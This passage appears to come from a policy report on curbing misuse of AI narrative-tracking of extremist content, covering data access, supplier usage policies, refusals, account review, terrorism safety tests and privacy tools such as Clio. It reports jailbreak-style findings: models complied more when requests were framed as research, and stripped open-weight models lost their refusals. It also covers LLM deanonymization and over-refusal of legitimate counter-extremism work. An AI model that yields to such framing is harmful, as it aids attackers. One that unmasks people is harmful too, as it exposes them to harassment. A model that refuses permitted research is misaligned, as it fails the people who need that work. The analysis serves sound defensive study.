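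Other archives have similar checks. Norway's Jihadi Document Repository asks applicants to register by email because some of the material is sensitive (*About the Repository*). READ, another collection of documents on extremism, accepts applications from researchers, practitioners and technology companies. GIFCT members can also access it through their own portal (GIFCT, 2026).

Tech Against Terrorism's Terrorist Content Analytics Platform has a narrower purpose. It collects material from verified terrorist channels and alerts technology companies when the same material appears on their services. The organisation's *Transparency Report* (2022) describes the platform's launch in November 2020 with support from the Canadian government. The alerts are free once a company has passed an initial check, according to the organisation's *Welcome to the Knowledge Sharing Platform*.

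The platform's archive also uses hash-sharing, as Tech Against Terrorism describes on the archive's page. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. A company can compare the hash of a terrorist video with the hashes of its users' uploads and find copies without holding the video itself. The hash is almost useless as propaganda or for audience research.

Narratives are harder to share as hashes because people retell them in new words, and a reworded post has a different hash. Embeddings can match a storyline across different wordings, but anyone who can match storylines this way can also use the embeddings to find a receptive audience.

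### The case for restriction

In *Thorny Roses* (2023), Kaffee, Arora and colleagues surveyed language researchers about dual use, which they defined as the malicious reuse of work that was not meant to cause harm. They also proposed a checklist that conferences could add to their ethics reviews. One of them, Zeerak Talat, later co-wrote IYKYK. The 2023 definition fits a propagandist better than an official who sincerely believes that everyone on a list of critics is an extremist, because that official doesn't see the search as malicious.

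One argument for restriction is that extremists adapt. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the more terrorists know about content moderation, the more easily they can change their methods to get around it, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. With a downloaded copy of a trained classifier, for example, a propagandist can reword a post until the classifier no longer flags it, and nobody else will see the failed attempts. If the developers kept the classifier on their own server, they could at least notice someone submitting many versions of the same slogan.

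Restricting access also lets a team change its mind later. If it has shared a dataset with ten known researchers, it can stop sharing it and ask all ten to delete their copies. It can't do that once strangers have downloaded the data.

Some of the danger comes from collecting and labelling the data. Each post on Stormfront is already public, but collecting 9.3 million of them and labelling the vocabulary took a research team and paid experts. Someone who receives the finished collection skips that work. This helps people with little money or skill the most, and makes little difference to a state, which could do the work anyway.

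### The case for openness

Access rules that apply only to academics do not stop a propaganda contractor with a budget from getting data. GoLaxy claimed to collect posts from X in bulk without being vetted as a researcher. Bruns's notes record a related complaint that platforms argued academics would be careless with sensitive data while regularly selling such data to customers.

Restricting access may also shut out the people with the best reasons to study the material. A large university has lawyers and security staff who can help with an Article 40 application, but a three-person group that monitors far-right channels in one region usually doesn't. *Researching Jihadist Propaganda* (Winter, 2019) defended sites like Jihadology on the grounds that they open the material to a wider range of researchers, even though extremists might misuse them.

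Even careful archivists can lose their work. *Examining Extremism Research Takedowns Online* (Zelin, 2023) found that since 2019 technology companies had increasingly taken down extremism researchers' material, because the companies' filters are poor at distinguishing research from propaganda. If open archives disappear, companies and intelligence agencies will hold a larger share of the evidence.

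Applying for access can carry a risk too. The EU regulator publishes a summary of each approved request and may give the researchers' names to the platform. A government could use those names to refuse visas, as the US policy against disinformation researchers suggests. Confidential documents can also become public. In January 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives published the European Commission's decision on X with inconsistent redactions, according to Marsh and Seiling. A foreign researcher who hopes to work in the United States might reasonably hesitate to apply.

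The strongest objection to closed tools is that outsiders can't check them. The German team published its audit, so anyone can judge its filter, but outsiders can't judge the software that screens US visa holders. Sharing data only with vetted researchers creates a milder version of this problem, since peer reviewers can't see the data behind a result. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that very sensitive research may need new forms of peer review and publication.

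These objections are a much stronger argument for disclosing methods and error rates than for publishing people's names, because an auditor can check a tool without the public seeing its list of suspects.

### Does any gate work?

Access controls can keep unapproved people out without preventing misuse. Judging whether Jihadology's login works would require knowing whether the people it turned away found the same videos elsewhere. Jihadology says it aims to deny jihadists "easy access", which is a sensible and fairly modest goal. A login can probably deny casual visitors easy access, but determined visitors can look for the original channels.

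The memorandum for IYKYK depends on researchers keeping their word. It gives the team grounds to act against anyone who breaks it, but the team would first have to find out, and it can't see what researchers do with the dataset after downloading it. The EU's secure environments are more promising because the operator keeps logs and can prevent people from taking data away. However, no applications had been approved by mid-September, so no researcher had received non-public data through Article 40 and there was no evidence of how well the environments prevent misuse in practice.

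In the best-known failure, the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke in 2018, a researcher at Cambridge University had collected data on millions of Facebook users through an app and passed it to a political consultancy. A check of university affiliation would not have prevented this. Rules against passing data on might have prevented it if somebody had enforced them, and an environment that blocked data from leaving would have made it much harder.

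Restricting access may still be worthwhile without proof that it works, if it hinders legitimate users little and protects something dangerous. The case for restriction is weakest for code, because other people can easily rebuild it and need it to check the results. It is strongest for account lists, which are hard to replace because someone had to collect and analyse the posts to make them, and which almost nobody needs in full. The access levels suggested in the table are judgements made on this basis, and nobody has tested them as a set.

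| Item | Main misuse | Suggested access |
|---|---|---|
| Raw posts with user IDs | Looking up everything a person has written, or searching old posts under a new definition of extremism | Vetted researchers, for one approved project, in a secure environment |
| Lexicons of coded language | Flagging people who use the words innocently, or learning which codes moderators already know | Open for well-known terms, with warnings about ambiguous ones. Newly decoded terms go to moderators and vetted researchers first |
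| Trained classifiers | Scoring people as extremists, or rewording propaganda until it passes | Vetted users, through the developer's server, with published error rates |
| Code | Running the same analysis on critics or possible recruits | Open |
| Cluster reports without names | Choosing which storylines and wording to use | A general summary for the public, with current wording and channels only for people who will act on them |
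| Account lists | Harassment, police files, visa refusals and recruitment | No general release. Investigators look up individual accounts when there is evidence of a threat |

The access terms suggested here for lexicons are less strict than those de Kock and colleagues set. Many of the older codes are already public. For example, the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that fights antisemitism, explains "KLASP" on its website. Extremists know their own slang, so a glossary of established terms helps outsiders much more than it helps them.

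Cluster reports are the hardest to decide about. The hostel in the imagined report needs to know about the rumour this week, but that is also when the report would be most useful to a propagandist. Delaying publication by a few months would protect against misuse but wouldn't help the hostel, so the report's writers would have to warn the hostel directly and publish the rest later.

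## What can the companies that supply the models do?

Someone might upload 5,000 posts about an asylum hostel to a language model and ask for the main storylines and the most widely shared wording. That person could work for the hostel or for the people threatening it, and either would send the same request and get the same answer.

The company that supplies the model can't tell legitimate use from misuse by the text of a request alone, but it has other evidence. It holds the account's earlier requests and payment details, and it may see other accounts behaving similarly. Account reviews and identity checks use much more of this evidence than written rules and refusals do.

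### What the rules forbid

Customers accept a usage policy when they sign up. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers the Claude models, took effect in its current form on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect eight days later, while Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from December 2024. The table shows the rules that bear most on narrative tracking:

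| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | No use to "incite, facilitate, or promote violent extremism, terrorism, or hateful behavior" | No use for "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence" | No content that "facilitates violent extremism or terrorism" |
| Influence operations | No fake personas or outlets, no hidden sponsorship, and no tools for "deceptive campaigns" | No "foreign or domestic election interference", political campaigning or impersonation | No misleading claims about democratic processes "in order to deceive" |
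| Surveillance | No tracking of a person's "online activities, communications, or associations" without consent | No attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" people's private or sensitive information without authorisation | No content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent" |
| Exceptions | Aggregated or anonymised analysis, content moderation and journalism (surveillance rules only) | Case by case, for approved partners | Possible for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or for a substantial public benefit |

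Anthropic's exception for aggregated analysis covers a summary of the storylines in the hostel posts, but not listing and following the 900 accounts that repeated a storyline. Following those accounts is tracking even if somebody else collected the posts, because the rule also covers "analysis of previously collected data". The rule could also prohibit legitimate work, such as an investigator following one threatening account without its owner's consent. The exception for content moderation probably covers an investigator employed by a platform, but it may not cover one at a civil society group.

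The exception doesn't apply if the analysis serves a prohibited purpose. So a propagandist who wants the cluster report in order to write posts for fake accounts breaks Anthropic's rules, but the hostel's staff don't. The rule is sensible, but Anthropic can enforce it only if it learns about the fake accounts.

OpenAI's rule on campaigning is narrower. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as generating or distributing campaign messages at scale, for example for or against a candidate or party. Someone who used ChatGPT only to study an audience and wrote the messages elsewhere would not clearly fall under that definition.

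Governments can negotiate with suppliers over how they use the models. Anthropic prohibits using its models to suggest whom the police should investigate or to find content for a government to censor, but it may agree to different terms with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI requires customers to get its approval before any use for policing, intelligence or national security, and in its principles for such work it rules out support for "mass domestic surveillance". Neither company promises in its usage policy to publish the terms of these agreements, so outsiders may never learn which definition of extremism a government customer is using.

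Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models under conditions. Its *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* and *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* both list "violence or terrorism" among the unlawful activities that users must not plan, promote or further. But sorting public posts into storylines is usually lawful, so the terrorism clause wouldn't stop most of the misuse at issue here. Researchers and government agencies with a project that the rules prohibit can write to Meta to explain the project, according to the company's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*.

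### Refusals and their cost

Companies also train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to distinguish people who discuss violence in the news, history or fiction from people whose conversations start to move towards threats. This can work when users reveal their intentions during the conversation, but someone who wants a weekly summary of storylines has no reason to mention violence.

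A model could ask users why they want a summary of extremist posts, but anybody can claim to be a researcher. In Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), models' compliance with dangerous requests rose from 17% to 42% when testers changed only the stated reason, from causing harm to doing research. A company can reasonably tell its model to refuse bomb-making requests even when users say they are researchers, because very few researchers need the answer. If it did the same for summaries of extremist posts, it would turn away most of the people who have a good reason to ask.

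Over-refusal, when a model refuses a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one, already affects this kind of work. Refusals caused some of the failed summaries in the Telegram election study, but the team counted them together with other failures, so the total isn't a refusal rate. The GIFCT working group on AI lists over-moderation among the weaknesses of current safeguards, but it found only limited evidence on whether companies apply too few safeguards or too many.

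Even a low refusal rate can distort the results, because a model is most likely to refuse the most violent posts. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 posts call for violence, and that a model refuses to process half of those and 1% of the rest. It refuses 345 posts, or 3.5% of the total. Of the 9,655 posts it does process, 250 call for violence. An analyst who treats the refusals as random gaps would report that 2.6% of the posts call for violence, when the true figure is 5%. The analyst can correct this by counting the refusals and reading the refused posts by hand.

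The same refusals hinder a propagandist less. A propagandist who is looking for a grievance to exploit is mostly interested in the 9,500 milder posts, and the model processed almost all of them.

### Watching the account instead of the request

Some companies also run classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and can block them. Anthropic notes that a block doesn't by itself mean a user has broken the rules. According to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google uses both automated systems and human review. It notifies users of confirmed violations, may restrict their accounts for repeated violations, and lets them appeal.

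A classifier that reads one request at a time can't distinguish the propagandist from the hostel's staff any better than the model can. A reviewer who looks at an account over several weeks has a better chance, because propagandists eventually do something with their analysis. Bayes' rule shows how much each new piece of behaviour, *B*, should change the reviewer's mind:

$$\frac{P(\text{propagandist}\mid B)}{P(\text{analyst}\mid B)}=\frac{P(\text{propagandist})}{P(\text{analyst})}\times\frac{P(B\mid\text{propagandist})}{P(B\mid\text{analyst})}$$

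The last fraction compares how often propagandists and honest analysts do the thing in question. If both do it equally often, the fraction is 1 and the reviewer has learned nothing. The numbers in this table are invented, and they assume that 1 in 1,000 accounts asking for storyline summaries belongs to a propagandist:

| What the account does | Propagandists who do it | Analysts who do it | Chance that this is a propagandist |
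|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the storylines and the most shared wording | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Then asks for 200 comments in the voices of different local residents | 40% | 0.1% | 29% |
| Also shares a payment card with a dozen accounts doing the same | 50% | 1% | 95% |

The calculation generously assumes that the clues are independent. At 29%, a company would have good reason to have a person look more closely but not to impose an automatic ban, since an academic might want the comments to test a detector of fake accounts.

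This method depends on users carelessly doing everything in one place. OpenAI could connect propaganda and monitoring in the "Tech and Tariffs" case because requests for both came from the same group of accounts. The user who wanted help with a social media "probe" for extremist speech described the project to ChatGPT. If someone used an account only to request summaries and wrote the posts elsewhere, that account would stay in the first row of the table indefinitely.

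Account review also reduces privacy for honest users. A charity that uploads threats against its residents may not want strangers at an AI company to read them. The GIFCT working group acknowledges that putting privacy first can limit a company's ability to monitor misuse.

### Bans and published reports

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries the company doesn't serve, so it doesn't show how many of those accounts belonged to extremists or to people monitoring them. A ban also comes late for this kind of misuse, because the user keeps every summary already downloaded, and a list of receptive channels may stay useful for months.

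Some companies publish what they learn from the cases of misuse they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including influence operations and surveillance. Anthropic also shares intelligence with authorities and other companies when it considers this appropriate.

Threat reports of this kind have produced some of the best public evidence about who wants narrative tracking and why. But the company chooses which cases to include, and outsiders can't see the rest. The reports describe accounts that the company caught, but not how many it examined or how many honest users it suspended by mistake. Companies could publish those two numbers without exposing anybody, and doing so would help answer the question that the GIFCT working group left open.

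### Could researchers get verified access?

For some dual-use work, a company can relax its safeguards after checking who the user is. Anthropic gives its Cyber Verification Program and its Life Sciences Verification Program as examples. None of the three companies' usage policies mentions a programme for counter-extremism, so a researcher whose project breaks a rule would have to seek an individual exception, such as OpenAI's for approved partners. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says its exceptions cover certain journalistic and academic uses. Some researchers may have private arrangements, but a small group that doesn't know about them can't apply.

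The cybersecurity approach would be hard to copy. Anthropic allows people to test the security of systems that they own or have the owner's permission to test. A hospital can sign a letter allowing somebody to attack its own network, and the AI company can check the letter. Nobody can sign such a letter for a white supremacist forum, so the company would have to judge the project instead, using evidence such as ethics approval, a plan for protecting names and a deletion date. These resemble the conditions that European regulators apply to platform data, and small groups would struggle to meet them for the same reasons.

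The programme would also need a narrow purpose. Verified users could reasonably get fewer refusals when they ask a model to translate, label or explain violent material. They don't need permission to profile private individuals, and the company shouldn't grant it just because someone has a police badge or a government email address. The company would also hold a list of people who study extremism, which a government might demand to see.

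### What the terrorism tests measured

In October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism released the results of tests on more than 130 AI models, three in five of which failed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that the researchers sent hundreds of requests that somebody planning an attack might make. Some began by stating that the user was a terrorist and wanted to cause mass harm.

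A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100, or if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. This strict standard is reasonable when a single answer could help to kill many people, but a model that failed may have refused nearly everything. The overall failure rate also depends on which models the researchers chose. Every model with its safeguards removed failed, so including more of them would have raised the rate.

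An earlier pilot, in July, gives a better idea of typical answers. Tech Against Terrorism graded almost 2,500 responses from 27 models:

- Models refused outright in 57% of cases.
- In another 15%, they began with a refusal or warning and then supplied the content anyway.
- About a third of all responses gave help beyond what a web search would easily find.

*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) explains that these figures are probably too low because the testers asked each question once, in English, without following up, and covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on their list. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, did best, so a developer doesn't have to keep its weights private to train a model that refuses well. Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, which has offered to help developers with testing and so has an interest in showing that they need it.

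The tests measure whether a model will help with terrorist activity, not whether it will help somebody misuse an analysis of narratives. A model can refuse to help somebody attack a demonstration and still sort posts to find out who plans to attend it, so a good score doesn't show that a model will refuse this kind of misuse. *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100. The same small model appeared in the code for the "Qianyue" assistant for monitoring protests.

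A test for this kind of misuse would have to cover a whole account. The usual tests use requests that every model should refuse, such as bomb-making questions, and no request for storylines fits that description. Testers could instead set up pairs of accounts that send identical requests for summaries. One account would then help a council answer a rumour, while the other would write comments for fake residents. The company would pass if it noticed the second account and left the first one alone. Only the company can run its full monitoring system, so it would have to invite the testers in.

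Developers are inconsistent even in how they treat attack planning. In *Closing the Gap*, Heath (2026) compared the frameworks in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set out the most serious dangers they prepare for. None treats terrorism and violent extremism as a separate risk, although OpenAI's mentions terrorists as possible users of chemical, biological and similar weapons. System cards, the documents companies publish about individual models, also vary in their coverage. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 includes extremism in its tests of forbidden content, and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lists it as a test scenario, but Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language. Heath, who founded a start-up that turns such tests into policy, wants companies to do more of them.

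### Tests for each movement

Czerwinsky and Macdonald want companies to change what their tests contain and how often they run them. They found that much AI-generated extremist material falls below the thresholds of current safeguards, which tend to screen for obvious names, slogans and calls to violence. They recommend that developers test separately for the language, symbols and habits of each kind of extremist, and publish the results in system cards and transparency reports.

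This could help narrative tracking in a way they don't discuss. The German filter and the models tested on incel slang needed knowledge of a movement to judge its posts. A test built around one movement could measure two errors: producing material in the movement's code when asked, and refusing to explain the same code to a moderator. A single score for "violent extremism" might hide the fact that a model makes both errors.

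Such tests need specialists and regular updates, since slang changes quickly. Publishing every test item would show extremists which terms the model recognises, so it makes sense for developers to publish the scores and keep most of the items private.

### Sharing signals between companies

Czerwinsky and Macdonald's other main proposal is a regular channel for AI companies and social media platforms to share signs of misuse. Each sees only part of an operation. An AI company might see an account ask every Monday for the most shared wording in five Telegram channels. On Tuesday, a social media platform might see 40 new accounts using that wording. Either pattern could be innocent, but together they would justify an investigation.

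Czerwinsky and Macdonald suggest building on two existing bodies. GIFCT set up a Signals Community of Practice in early 2026 for its members and for companies preparing to join. The Frontier Model Forum brings together the leading AI developers to share information about safety, though it doesn't specialise in extremism. They also want a route for outside researchers and prevention workers to contribute what they see on small websites that would never join such a forum.

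Existing systems are poorly suited to detecting misuse of language models. GIFCT's shared database holds hashes of known terrorist material, and Heath points out that it covers pieces of content, not signs that somebody is misusing a model. A request for storylines produces no file to match against the database. Companies would have to describe behaviour instead, such as a sequence of requests or a group of linked accounts, which is much easier to misread than a copy of a known video.

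Companies that share signals could also spread mistakes. If one company mistakes a researcher for a propagandist and tells the others, the researcher might lose several accounts in a week and not know which company to appeal to. The damage would be worse if the signal reached a government with a broad definition of extremism. Companies could reduce the risk by sharing patterns first, sharing names only when each company has found its own evidence, and giving each signal an expiry date.

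GIFCT's longer-term plans include a safeguard that would itself be dual-use. Its working group proposed a system that traces campaigns across platforms, measures "narrative velocity" (how fast storylines move between platforms) and shows the results to vetted partners and researchers on a dashboard. The group wants to do this without exposing personal information. Propagandists and intelligence services would also want such a tool, and GIFCT would have to decide who counts as a vetted partner.

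### When no supplier is watching

All of these measures except the licence terms depend on a company supplying the model as a service. A person who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer has no account for a provider to review. Hadley notes that there are also no logs, and that no provider can withdraw access. Meta's licence can forbid using the model for terrorism, but Meta would have to learn about a violation from somebody else.

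The usual worry about open-weight models is that people can remove their safeguards. The original Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 on Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, and a modified version scored about 3. The organisation counted more than 29,000 repositories advertising uncensored or unprotected models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. It found no evidence that terrorists or extremists were using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. According to The Express Tribune, Hugging Face said that it regularly removes content that breaks its policies, but that some of Tech Against Terrorism's recommendations could undermine open research.

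Hadley proposes that developers try to remove a model's safeguards before publishing it and report what happened, and that websites and hosting companies take some responsibility for the modified versions they distribute or run. Hadley doesn't want to ban open-weight models. These are sensible proposals where the concern is attack planning.

Refusals that nobody could remove would do little to prevent narrative tracking, because tracking doesn't require removing a safeguard. The German team only had to give Qwen3.5 written instructions. A model with such refusals would still summarise storylines, unless its developer had also made it useless to researchers.

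Model size also offers little protection. Hadley describes Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters whose developer published the weights in July 2026, as too large to run on home hardware. But narrative tracking can use far smaller models, such as the one in the German filter or Llama 3.1 8B.

Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers are in a better position, since they can require accounts, keep logs and set their own rules. Hadley suggests that they check customers who use modified models at scale. They could apply the same checks to customers who process millions of posts about named people. But a company that only rents out chips doesn't normally monitor what its customers do with them, and a state agency can buy its own chips. No American supplier's rules would have affected GoLaxy's use of DeepSeek.

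Suppliers still catch people who could have used an open-weight model instead. The promoters of the Qianyue assistant, for example, had one but still went to ChatGPT for help. Such users will probably keep returning to commercial models for convenience, at least while those models are better. Companies therefore have a reason to invest in reviewing accounts, especially those used to ask about named people or to write for fake personas.

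The case for making models refuse more summaries is much weaker. A propagandist who meets a refusal can switch to a free model the same afternoon. An academic can also switch, but would then be doing sensitive work on a system where nobody else would notice mistakes or abuse. The hostel's manager, who needs to answer a rumour but doesn't know how to install a language model, would go without the summary.

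## How can a tracking tool be built to limit misuse?

The people who build a tracking tool decide what it stores, what it shows and who sees it. For example, if the tool never makes a list of account names, nobody can steal the list or hand it to a minister. Choices like this can make it harder to use the tool to choose propaganda, watch a government's critics, or harass or mislabel people whose posts it has analysed.

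Safeguards built into a tracking tool mainly protect against misuse by people who get hold of a responsible team's results, and by whoever runs the tool after that team. They can't stop someone from building a separate tool without safeguards.

### Clio's four layers

The best-documented example comes from outside counter-extremism. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system that shows what people use its Claude chatbot for without analysts reading the conversations. The company renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to the announcement (Anthropic, *Clio*, 2024).

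Clio works much like the German pipeline, but it clusters short summaries of the conversations instead of the full text. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, the accompanying paper, estimate that the whole process costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations. They built in four layers of privacy protection:

1. The model that summarises conversations has instructions to leave out names, places and other private details.
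2. Clio drops any cluster with too few accounts or too few conversations.
3. The model that describes the clusters also has instructions to leave out private details.
4. Another model, called the auditor, reads the descriptions, and Clio removes any cluster whose description is too revealing.

The auditor scores each text from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). A score of 3, which might narrow the author down to a few thousand people, is acceptable. Tamkin and colleagues used the auditor to test the layers on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with 1.5% of the summaries. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

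These figures depend on the auditor, so they would leave out any private detail that it overlooks. The team checked the auditor on 1,237 examples, about half of which contained invented private details, and it classified 98% correctly. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio on synthetic medical conversations and found that private details could sometimes get past all the layers, including the auditor, though much less often in large samples.

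Clio also has to describe the conversations accurately. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, it assigned 94% to the correct category out of 20. Accuracy fell to 84% on synthetic harmful conversations, including discussions glorifying violence and extremism. Tamkin and colleagues think this is partly because the model was evasive about such material, which also made the test conversations worse.

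Analysing groups instead of individuals may work almost as well when the question is broad. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) reports that analysing Clio's clusters gave similar results to analysing individual conversations on questions such as how much different occupations use AI. A tracking team that only wants to know which storylines are common probably would not need a record of each person's views.

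Tamkin and colleagues name several remaining risks. All the layers could miss the same detail, someone could use Clio to interfere with civil liberties, and automatic bans could hit innocent users who end up in a suspicious cluster. A description could also reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any one member. This risk is especially serious for a tracking tool, because a label about "worshippers at the town's mosque" would affect the whole congregation.

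To limit misuse of Clio, Anthropic restricts access, keeps as little data as it can, and doesn't let the tool analyse conversations by location. The restriction on location would be difficult to apply to a tracking tool, because a warning about threats to a hostel has to include the hostel's town.

Instructions can also reduce mislabelling. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model asked to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however minor. It also says Clio's descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the instructions slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Anthropic recommends letting the model answer "nothing notable". The German pipeline prompted the model for an enemy and a manipulative angle in every cluster, so the same option could have helped there.

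### What a minimum group size hides

A minimum group size protects people in small groups, but a threat analyst is often looking for a small group. Suppose a tool finds five groups of accounts in posts about the asylum hostel:

| What the group discusses | Accounts | Minimum of 25 | Minimum of 100 | Minimum of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council hiding crimes | 12,000 | Shown | Shown | Shown |
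| The hostel taking money from the hospital | 1,800 | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Parents' worries about one school | 400 | Shown | Shown | Hidden |
| Abuse that members of a mosque have received | 30 | Shown | Hidden | Hidden |
| Plans to burn the hostel down | 30 | Shown | Hidden | Hidden |

With a minimum of 1,000 accounts, the report still covers 97% of the 14,260 accounts, so it is a good guide to the main storylines. This minimum protects the parents and the mosque members, but it also hides the 30 people planning arson. Lowering it to 25 would reveal the people planning arson and the mosque members, and no minimum can separate the two groups because they are the same size.

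OpenAI publishes results from its own analysis of conversations only when they combine data from at least 100 users, according to Annamalai and colleagues. Clio sets minimums for both accounts and conversations, and a tracking tool should set them for both accounts and posts. Thirty people could reach the German pipeline's minimum of 400 posts by posting 14 times each. Even with a minimum number of accounts, one person with 1,000 fake accounts would look like a large group.

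Readers can sometimes work out what a report has hidden. In an example from Anthropic, a report on 100 conversations lists 70% as showing low frustration and 29% as showing medium frustration, so the remaining conversation must have shown high frustration. Rounding the numbers makes this inference harder.

Another solution is to make the minimum slightly random, so that a group's appearance never proves that a particular person belongs to it. In *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026), the software adds a random whole number to the size of each group and shows the group only if the result is at least 50. The probability of adding the number *z* is

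$$P(z)=\frac{1-e^{-\varepsilon}}{1+e^{-\varepsilon}}\,e^{-\varepsilon|z|}$$

A smaller *ε* means more randomness and therefore more privacy. If *ε* is 0.5, a group of 49 people has a 38% chance of appearing and a group of 50 has a 62% chance. The fiftieth person multiplies the chance by about 1.65, which is *e*<sup>0.5</sup>. A group of 30 has a chance of about 1 in 35,000, so the arsonists would still be hidden.

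Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record makes only a limited difference to what a system is likely to publish. The guarantee doesn't depend on a language model finding and removing every private detail. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system similar to Clio with this guarantee at every stage. Google has since used it to study requests for AI images, as reported in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026).

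Annamalai and colleagues found that Urania protected private details much better than Clio's auditor did, but less well with weaker privacy settings. They also note that Urania loses useful information, such as coverage of some topics. Kairouz helped develop and test Urania, so a comparison by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

Urania's guarantee also applies to one conversation at a time. It would give weaker protection to someone with 500 posts on a forum, because each post adds to what the results could reveal about them. A tracking tool would need to protect everything an account has written as a single unit, which would require more randomness and lose more detail in the results.

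### When removing names isn't enough

Many teams replace usernames with codes before they share posts. The text can still contain clues to who wrote it, such as the author's job, town or interests. A patient investigator could always piece them together, but language models make this much faster and cheaper.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The team removed the links and other direct identifiers, then had a language model try to identify the users. It named 226 correctly (67%) and gave the wrong name for 25.

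These users hadn't tried to hide, so people who carefully conceal their identities would probably be harder to find. But the system also seemed to identify 9 of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted for privacy. The researchers had to judge those matches themselves, so the exact number is uncertain.

Wrong identifications are a danger too. At the rates from the Hacker News test, someone who ran such a system on the 900 accounts in the imagined hostel report would correctly name about 600 people and wrongly name about 67. Those 67 could face harassment or a police file over posts they never wrote.

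In *TERAGRAM*, Golovin, Mohr and colleagues (2026) collected 5.95 billion public Telegram messages from about 712,000 channels and groups. To remove identities, they replaced usernames and personal names with hashes before storing them, reduced phone numbers to the country code, and left out images and videos. They also prioritized widely forwarded chats, partly because people in smaller ones might not expect a large audience.

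Anyone can download the metadata, which includes the times of messages, forwards and replies, but researchers have to request the text. Withholding the text probably protects people more than the hashes do, because it removes most of the clues a language model could use to identify them. A researcher who gets the text also gets those clues, and a code still links each account's messages. Golovin and colleagues advise users not to try to identify people, but this depends on users' goodwill.

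TeraGram doesn't hide public channels, and its open metadata is enough for some network mapping. The study of US election chats, for example, identified communities from forwarded messages alone. The dataset therefore does more to protect private users than to stop propagandists from finding influential channels.

### Separating storylines from people

A tool can report on storylines without scoring anyone. It could count how many accounts repeated a storyline and then delete the record of which accounts they were. This would avoid the huge numbers of false alarms that come from searching a whole population for a few terrorists. It would also leave no list of accounts for an official or harasser to use. But investigators couldn't go straight from a storyline to the people spreading it.

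Anthropic runs two versions of Clio. The research version has all four privacy layers, while the safety version has no minimum group size and no auditor. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that results from the safety version can be linked to individual accounts, and that only a small number of authorised staff can see them.

The safety version of Clio found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but the pattern across them did. Staff investigated the accounts before removing them, and Anthropic doesn't ban anyone automatically based on a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is still poor at finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

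A police force could copy this arrangement and publish careful reports while its officers looked up anyone they liked. To prevent that, it could put reporting and lookups under different managers and require evidence of a threat before anyone looks up a name. It could also log the reason for every lookup and any change to the definition of extremism.

People should also review the software's findings before anyone acts on them, and they need enough time to do it properly. Reviewing 50,000 flagged people for five minutes each would take about 4,200 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. Reviewers should read the posts before they see the model's reasons. The person who checked the German filter disagreed with some of its verdicts at first, but accepted its reasoning in most of those cases.

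### Audits, deletion and appeals

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies that used Clio. The groups saw only the summarised results. Before sharing these, Anthropic's staff read every cluster description and altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study for privacy or safety reasons.

Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users from the results. They identified nobody, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source program. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially in response.

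Annamalai and colleagues think the audit assumed too weak an attacker, because giving outsiders more access creates new opportunities for misuse. Anthropic considered a similar threat and judged it possible but impractical. The audit is still good evidence that an ordinary outsider would struggle to identify people from these results.

The audit didn't cover Anthropic's internal use of Clio. A similar audit of a government's tracking tool could therefore find its public reports safe but miss that officials were using the tool to watch critics. To detect that, auditors would need to see the tool's definitions, its lookup logs and a sample of the people it had flagged.

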